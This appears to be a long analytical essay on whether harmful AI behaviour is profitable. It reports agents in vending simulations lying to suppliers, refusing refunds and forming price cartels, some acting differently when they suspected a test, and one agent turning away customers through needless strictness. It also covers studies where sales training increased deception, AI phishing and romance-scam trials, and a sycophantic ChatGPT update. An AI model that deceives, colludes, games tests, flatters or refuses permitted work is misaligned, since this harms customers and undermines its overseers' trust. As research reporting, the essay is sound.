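| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, ignored refund requests, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Among the models that fixed prices and deceived others |
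| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, but proposed a minimum price and then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Avoided refunds, lied to suppliers, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never accepted collusion |

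Earnings and conduct don't predict each other in the table. The two models with the cleanest records are at the top and bottom of the table. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol are closely related and had similar earnings, but only one of them lied. The table also can't show whether cheating increases earnings, because that would require knowing what the same model would have earned if it had behaved differently.

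The records do give some idea of how much particular kinds of cheating were worth. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds for faulty products and, in its year-end review, listed this as a successful strategy that had "saved hundreds of dollars", a small part of its balance of about $8,000. TechRepublic reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance.

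The models gained more by lying to suppliers. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had in fact bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its existing supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, which cut the model's cost per soda by 26%. In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

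GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that a good bargainer can get low prices without making anything up. Andon Labs attributes the highest scores to competence, saying that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

The score also leaves out the cost of running the model, which a real owner would have to pay. At list prices, a year's run costs $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

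### Better conduct and lower earnings

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. At first glance, this suggests that honesty reduces profit.

Most of the loss came from poor business decisions rather than scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced its Coke well above its rivals' and kept that price after sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

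Andon Labs then ran the model with a lower reasoning setting, and it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. The company guesses that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory, so the model had to replace its records with summaries more than twice as often and lost information. If changing one setting can affect earnings that much, a difference in earnings between two models is weak evidence of how much good conduct reduces profit.

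Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and didn't profit from it. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price agreement, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude. GPT-5.5 never accepted any, and it finished ahead of Fable 5. It had also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in an earlier round.

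Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because if both models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Even after adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordinating was more than double Opus 4.8's.

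Opus 5.5 is a more encouraging case for Anthropic because it didn't collude, while Opus 5 had colluded at every opportunity. Opus 5.5 also made about $1,950 less than Opus 5 in solo runs, which the lack of collusion can't explain.

### Agents that suspect a test

Many of these agents wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a model might treat real customers better, or it might treat them just as badly if it mistook them for part of a test.

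Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation, but that doesn't excuse everything it did. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival, reasoning that it could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Similarly, Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products between rivals.

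A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower its score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper that introduced the test, including that every product had a set sensitivity to price. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the published description of the test mentions bankrupt suppliers and demands for refunds. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would run a business it believed was real.

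Another reason for caution is that the instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make the balance the only thing that counts. An ordinary employer wants profit but also expects staff to obey the law, and new employees know this without being told. Some people would probably cheat too if they were given the same instructions, worked anonymously and had managers who ignored complaints. The test is a good way to find out what a model will do under those conditions, but it can't show how often businesses create them.

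TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 that same week as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may deceive rarely across a broad set of tests but often in one that rewards deception.

### Shops with real customers

In real shops, agents have instead failed mostly because people took advantage of them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Its instructions were much like those in the simulation, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and when somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

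By August 2025, seven AI-run vending machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Another, at the Wall Street Journal, went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that bankruptcy and links to a reporter's account of a larger shop that was run by an Andon Labs agent, had no customers and was losing money quickly.

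All of these agents would have failed a test based on profit, which is partly fair, because an agent that gives its stock to anyone with a good story isn't fit to run a shop. But the test would have measured their competence. Gullibility can keep an agent from making money and also let a fraudster use it, and neither fault resembles the calculated lies of Opus 5.5.

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a test closer to Suleyman's, in which agents choose their own business and trade with the public. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a website and no human help. The agents had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours, and they could not send unsolicited messages to strangers.

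All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms for a business, turned away customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false date of birth |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Twice entered made-up dates of birth, promised things it did not have |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it rejected an actor who wanted to play Father Christmas and could have come in time. Claude Fable 5.2 did the most useful work in the ordinary sense, because it was the only model that strangers paid more than once. Its business selling same-day funeral programmes brought in $338, more than any other, but also made the largest loss, which Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*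 puts at $503.

Three days are too short to judge a business, since advertising often pays off later. Within that period, though, the model that did least ranked highest on profit. The most dishonest of the three came last, but it made only one sale, so its dishonesty can hardly have affected the result. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

### Training on sales and pressure from targets

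Vending-Bench tests models that have already been trained. A developer could also train a model to sell, which would reinforce any cheating that increased sales. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained models this way in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed what they valued, and the name is often used for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. A model wrote competing sales pitches for a product, and a group of simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winners. They repeated the exercise with election speeches and social media posts. The abstract gives these results:

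| Setting | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 pitches had been deceptive before training, a 14% rise would bring that to between 11 and 12. The increases appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The training reinforced whatever won, without rewarding deception itself.

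The customers in El and Zou's experiment saw only the sales pitch. They could not inspect the product, return it or warn anyone, so the experiment tested a market where buyers cannot check quality. It gives good reason to worry about training on clicks and votes, where people seldom find out that they were misled. It is weaker evidence about products that customers use every day. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies sell, and an AI judge decided what counted as deceptive.

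Targets can have a similar effect without training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues (2025), puts an agent in 40 workplace scenarios where an ethical, legal or safety rule conflicts with the numerical target used to measure its performance. In one version of each scenario, the instructions effectively order the agent to get the result. In the other, the only pressure comes from the target, so an agent that breaks the rule does so on its own initiative.

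Li and colleagues tested 12 models from late 2025. The share of scenarios with a violation ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and was between 30% and 50% for nine of the models. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models, had the highest rate. Models often judged the same actions unethical when asked about them separately, much as Fable 5 had called price-fixing illegal before proposing it.

The range across models matters more than the average. All 12 models faced the same targets, and one almost never broke a rule, so pressure to perform doesn't make violations inevitable. But a buyer who sees only that an agent reached its target can't tell whether it did the work or falsified a record.

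### Prices above the competitive level

Cartels raise profit by overcharging customers who may never know it. Economists compare a cartel's prices with the competitive price, which sellers reach when each does the best it can given what the others charge, and the monopoly price, which they would choose if they acted as a single firm.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated market with two sellers. For 100 potential customers and a product that costs $1 to supply, the market works out roughly as follows:

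| | Competitive level | Monopoly level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| Customers who buy | 94 | 73 |
| Profit per seller | $22.30 | $33.80 |

At the monopoly price, each seller earns half as much again, 21 people go without and everyone else pays 45 cents more. To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues used the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

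The sellers were simple learning programs that started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and tried different prices until they found profitable ones. They generally reached a gain of 70% to 90%, or $30 to $33 each, on a scale where zero means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. The programs had also learned to punish each other for competing. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and over several rounds both returned to the high price.

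Such programs need a very large number of rounds to learn this, which makes them unrealistic in a changing market. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told pricing agents built on GPT-4 to maximize long-run profit in a similar market. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price, although nothing in the instructions suggested colluding. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability and lower when they included a statement that a cheaper product sells more. The agents often wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war.

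Pricing algorithms can keep prices high even without threats of punishment. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports on findings that even very simple algorithms can raise prices. In 2024, for example, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues proved that prices can come close to the monopoly level if one seller adopts a standard learning algorithm and the other chooses its best response. This is probably the clearest experimental case of profit rising along with harm, because neither seller has to misbehave in a way that a regulator could find in the code, emails or logs.

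It is unclear whether cartels would last outside the laboratory, and they often broke down in the Arena. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes TechCrunch's account of a round in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If the three agents could sell 90 bottles a day between them, each would earn $19.50 a day by keeping the agreement. An agent that undercut the others by a cent would sell all 90 and earn $57.60. If its rivals matched the cut the next day, it would soon lose that advantage, because three days of keeping the agreement earn slightly more than one day of breaking it. Undercutting is much more attractive when rivals are slow or trusting. Opus 5, which didn't win, broke 11 truces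 across its Arena runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

Other successful cartels lasted long enough to hurt customers. Futurism reports that the one Opus 4.6 organized raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that the agent congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked". Opus 4.8 raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% under one agreement, and threatened a rival with a price war when it suspected cheating.

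Jussi Keppo and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language models collude less when the sellers differ, as real companies do. The markup over competitive prices fell by more than half when one agent was less patient than the other, or had less data. Adding more sellers also reduced collusion. But pairing a large model with a smaller one did not help customers, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's prices. Shops that rent the same few models from the same few companies may be more alike than their owners realize.

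### Markets in which honesty pays

Most of these experiments lack the things that normally restrain a seller. Vending-Bench customers can complain, but an agent that ignores them cannot be taken to court and apparently does not damage its reputation. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. That seems to have been an accurate description of its situation.

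A modest fine would give the agent a financial reason to pay refunds. Suppose a refund costs $3 and an inspector investigates one in five ignored complaints. An agent that cares only about its balance would then pay the refund if the fine for ignoring it were above $15. The fine has to rise as inspections become rarer. If the inspector investigated only one in 100 ignored complaints, it would have to exceed $300.

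Reputation can have the same effect without an inspector. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested this on eBay with an established dealer in old postcards, who sold matched lots under his own name and under new names with no history. Buyers paid about 8% more when he used his own name, which had a good record. On sales of $10,000 a year, that premium would be worth $800, probably more than Opus 4.6 saved by withholding refunds. Even an entirely selfish agent in such a market could decide to pay refunds.

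Warranties help where buyers can't judge quality until after they have paid. Michael Lynch, Ross Miller and colleagues (1986) ran laboratory markets in which people traded goods of two qualities. Sellers tended to supply low-quality goods when buyers could not check and sellers could promise anything, but high-quality goods came to dominate when sellers had to honour what they advertised. The traders were people playing for small sums, but the effect depends on the rules of sale, so it should apply to any seller that responds to money. El and Zou's simulated customers had no such protection. Adding returns and refunds to their experiment might well have trained the models towards accuracy.

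Instructions are easier to add than any of this, and they sometimes work. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite being told to be truthful, so a company that keeps rewarding its models for sales can't rely on an instruction to prevent the deception that training encourages.

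Some evidence suggests that agents respond to the prospect of punishment as firms do. When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, it usually mentioned the risk of breaking the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "Ethics and integrity matter more". Penalties should work well on an agent that refuses because of the risk, as long as somebody is watching. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company's tentative explanation is that fraud is easier to detect. If that is right, stricter enforcement against visible offences could make such a model prefer the ones that are hardest to detect.

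## Whether AI makes scams more profitable

The agents in those experiments cheated simulated customers and suppliers, but Schwartz was worried about criminals who use AI to cheat real people. AI could raise their profits by making each attempt cheaper or by making more attempts succeed. Researchers have tested both possibilities on volunteers without taking anyone's money. The effect on real losses is much harder to measure, because victims seldom know what software a scammer used and scammers don't report their earnings.

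### Trials on volunteers

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing private information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing emails written by AI with those written by human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and counted how many in each group clicked the emailed link.

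| Source of the email | Share who clicked | Time counted per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI with a person checking | 56% | About 4 minutes |

The AI matched the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the two-point lead in the last row is a difference of half a person. Both the AI and the experts did far better than ordinary spam, probably mostly because they tailored their emails much more closely to the recipients.

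The clear advantage of AI was its cost, about four cents per email. Heiding and colleagues estimated what this would mean for a scammer's earnings:

expected profit = (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × size of the payment) − sending costs − cost of the scammer's time

The calculation assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. An AI email then earns $1.72 on average and costs five cents, including a cent for sending it. At one minute per email, a scammer using AI makes about $100 an hour after those costs. An expert who spends half an hour on each email makes about $3.45 an hour. If the scammer's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, phishing with AI makes a profit of about $95 an hour, while phishing without it loses about $2 an hour.

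Heiding and colleagues conclude from assumptions like these that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Only the click rates come from the experiment. The $136 is an industry estimate, and the 2.35% is the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. At the lowest conversion rate they considered, 0.6%, an American who could earn the average wage elsewhere would lose $11 an hour by phishing with AI. The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they think their profit estimates are probably too high.

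Counting half an hour of expert time for each recipient also favours AI. In the experiment, the experts wrote a single email and sent it to their whole group. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, which raises the experts' profit to about $81 an hour, not far below AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to work less well on a larger and more varied audience, which is where AI's cost advantage would matter.

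Older people may be easier to deceive than students. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. Nobody received a phishing email written by a person, so we can't tell from the trial whether AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers may also have been unusually cautious, because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. People who click a link don't necessarily lose money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, said he had nearly lost money in a real scam not long before, but his bank declined the payment.

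The best evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone before proposing a fake investment. For a week, 22 people exchanged text messages with two strangers, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported more trust in the AI.

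The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the AI was not compared with professional criminals. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may have affected the result. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying.

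Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, largely by text message. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the AI needed to replace them.

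That finding weakens the case for a huge rise in profits. The estimate of $95 an hour is based on the assumption that a scammer's time is worth at least a Russian wage, but a gang that pays its workers little or nothing saves much less by replacing them with AI. AI may have become cheaper relative to those workers since the interviews, because token prices have fallen sharply.

AI can also reduce scammers' profits by helping their targets. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. If every inbox had a filter that good, the average AI phishing email in their calculation would earn less than the five cents it costs to send. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that the filter wouldn't flag ordinary mail. Heiding and Lermen also point out that attackers can use the same models to refine their messages until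 they get through.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the latest annual summary of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to count complaints involving AI separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3%). The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,300 in the rest.

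The type of scam may explain much of this difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $8.6 billion was lost to investment scams, of which $632 million was linked to AI. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-linked losses but only 41% of all losses. Their average loss is also unusually high, at about $118,000 per complaint, based on the 72,984 complaints reported in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Any group of complaints with a large share of investment scams will therefore have a high average loss, whether or not AI made the scams more effective.

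The FBI's count of AI scams depends on what victims notice. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that the AI category consists of complaints that "contained references to" AI. A victim can't tell that a scammer used a chatbot to translate a letter, and the more convincing an AI imitation of a relative's voice is, the less likely anyone is to report it as AI. The FBI accepts that its figures may be too low. The category could also include some complaints by mistake, since someone who lost money on shares in a fake AI company might well mention AI even if the scammer never used it.

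Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, but this doesn't show how much AI contributed either. The FBI has no figure for AI-related losses in earlier years, and total losses could have grown for many other reasons.

### Scams that pay AI vendors

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, looks at payments instead of complaints. Many cryptocurrency transactions leave a public record, so Chainalysis can see when scammers who take victims' money also pay vendors of AI tools. Burns Koven (2026) presented the results to a US Senate committee in January, in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. The vendors were Chinese, often did business on the messaging service Telegram, and sold language models and software for faking faces.

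| | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Scams that paid AI vendors took in about 4.5 times as much as scams that did not. Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Dividing daily takings by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI group and $133 for the others. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI group received many more payments of about the same size.

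The gap could also arise if AI had no effect on gangs' revenue. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 gangs, 100 are large and take in $5 million each, while 900 are small and take in $500,000 each. Large gangs have more money to spend on tools, so 60 of them buy AI, compared with 40 of the small ones. The average buyer then takes in $3.2 million and the average non-buyer $700,000, almost exactly Chainalysis's figures.

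Other results in the same testimony suggest that something like this is happening. Scams that used ready-made phishing kits took in 688 times as much as ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. Gangs that buy in bulk are probably large already, since a batch of fake accounts is unlikely to make the same gang 238 times richer.

Chainalysis could also be underestimating AI's effect. As Burns Koven acknowledges, many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, and Chainalysis can't see those purchases. If AI helps these scammers make more money, some of the extra money is counted in the comparison group's takings. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they started using AI, and compare them with similar gangs that never used it.

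In March, INTERPOL (2026) stated that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Chainalysis reported the same ratio, and INTERPOL's figure may come from the same data. If so, "profitable" is the wrong word, because Chainalysis measured revenue, and gangs that take in more may also spend more on staff, tools and money laundering.

INTERPOL is more cautious about the total cost of fraud. It gives $442 billion as "one estimate" of worldwide losses in 2025. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes its warning that the cost is hard to estimate, partly because so many victims never report their losses.

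### What the AI provider earns

Almost all the money from a successful scam goes to the scammer and their helpers. In the earlier example, the AI company received $25 of the $5,000 that victims lost. Under the phishing calculation's assumptions, one successful fraud takes about 79 AI emails, so the AI provider receives about $3.16 for every $136 stolen, or 2.3%.

At that rate, the $893 million in AI-linked losses reported to the FBI would have brought AI providers about $21 million. OpenAI alone took in $13 billion in 2025. The same rate applied to the worldwide estimate of $442 billion would give about $10 billion, but only if every fraudster used paid AI that heavily. The true figure is probably much closer to $21 million, although nobody has measured it.

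Some criminals use AI without paying for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the customer's account. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. In such cases the provider is paid as usual, and its records attribute both the activity and the revenue to the legitimate business that owns the key.

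### What Meta earns from advertisements

A platform that sells advertising space to scammers can earn far more from fraud. Two Reuters investigations from late 2025, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This figure covers more than fraud, since it includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products. According to another document, advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

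According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win the auctions in which Meta sells advertising space. The penalty was meant to drive scammers away, but it also raised Meta's income from each scam advertisement that remained. If such a penalty raised prices by 25% and cut the number of scam advertisements by 20%, revenue from them wouldn't change. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that tests in the months after the penalty began showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

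Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy. In the first half of 2025, the team that checked suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

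Chinese advertisers spent over $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. On sales of $18 billion, a cut of ten percentage points amounts to $1.8 billion a year in revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

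Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give the new figure. He added that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that neither users nor honest advertisers want scams on Meta's platforms. The documents record plans to reduce the share of revenue from banned advertisements to 5.8% in 2027.

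These figures show that a very profitable company can earn billions from fraud while also working to reduce it, but they don't show how many of the scammers used AI.

### Bans and scam detection by AI companies

AI companies give up some revenue by banning scammers. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar policy of banning accounts involved in misuse, and its September report includes a network of fake dating apps. These bans are consistent with the argument that markets reward safety, because they probably cost very little in lost sales, while a reputation for helping fraudsters could cost a great deal.

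OpenAI found that scammers mainly used its models to speed up work they already did, such as translating messages, writing social media posts, and allocating desks and dormitory places. This is consistent with the phishing trial, in which AI made emails cheaper to produce but no more persuasive than those written by experts.

Many people also use ChatGPT to check whether a message is a scam. OpenAI estimates that they do this millions of times a month, up to three times as often as people use it to carry out scams. If people made three million checks a month and the ratio were exactly three, scammers would still be using ChatGPT a million times a month. That would be a tiny share of use for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the number of uses is a poor measure of harm, because one check usually protects one person, while a scammer can send one message to thousands.

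OpenAI's estimate also depends on how much fraud it can recognize. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 simulated romance-scam conversations. The tools correctly identified none of them, because the early stages of such a scam look like ordinary friendship. A provider can look for other signs, such as many accounts working together, but it may need outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that had contacted perhaps hundreds of targets. OpenAI began to investigate only after a tip from WhatsApp, and it doesn't know how much the victims lost. It has found that banned groups very often try to start again.

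The companies' case studies can't fill this gap. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's 2025 report compares two uses of ChatGPT but doesn't give either as a share of all use. Even a share of use would not be a share of revenue, since some accounts are free and some customers buy far more tokens than others.

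Suppose that two AI companies each take in $10 billion a year, with the same prices and costs. Fraudsters provide 0.1% of one company's revenue ($10 million) and 5% of the other's ($500 million), but the companies' published accounts would be identical. Nothing in the evidence suggests that real AI companies are close to 5%, and scammers spend only a small share of their takings on tokens, which is a reason to expect a much lower figure. Somebody would have to examine the customers to measure the real share. Meta's staff did this for its advertisers, and the company still disputes their estimate.

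## Cases of profitable harm and of danger without profit

Harmful uses of AI other than scams also make money. In 2025 and 2026 a popular chatbot won approval by flattering its users, websites sold fake nude pictures of real people, and fraudsters used bots to play AI-generated songs for royalties. Meanwhile, some of the most dangerous AI systems brought in little or no money.

Cases like these prove that profitable systems can cause harm and that unprofitable ones can be dangerous, but they can't show how often either happens. Journalists and investigators pick products that did something striking, and they rarely write about a bookkeeping program that made a modest profit and hurt no one. We therefore can't tell from a collection of scandals whether dangerous systems make money more often than harmless ones. Cases are more useful for explaining how people went wrong by relying on a particular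 measure of success.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

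During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

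The scores in this example are invented. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 6 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 from the main signal and 9 from users. If *w* is the weight given to users' approval, then

reward for honesty = 8 × (1 − *w*) + 6 × *w* = 8 − 2*w*

reward for flattery = 6 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 6 + 3*w*

Honesty scores higher than flattery as long as the weight *w* is below 0.4. At 0.3, honesty scores 7.4 and flattery 6.9, but at 0.5, honesty scores 7 and flattery 7.5. A developer who raised *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 would start training the model to flatter without asking for flattery.

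OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also tried it on a small number of users. In such trials, it looks at users' ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use the model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

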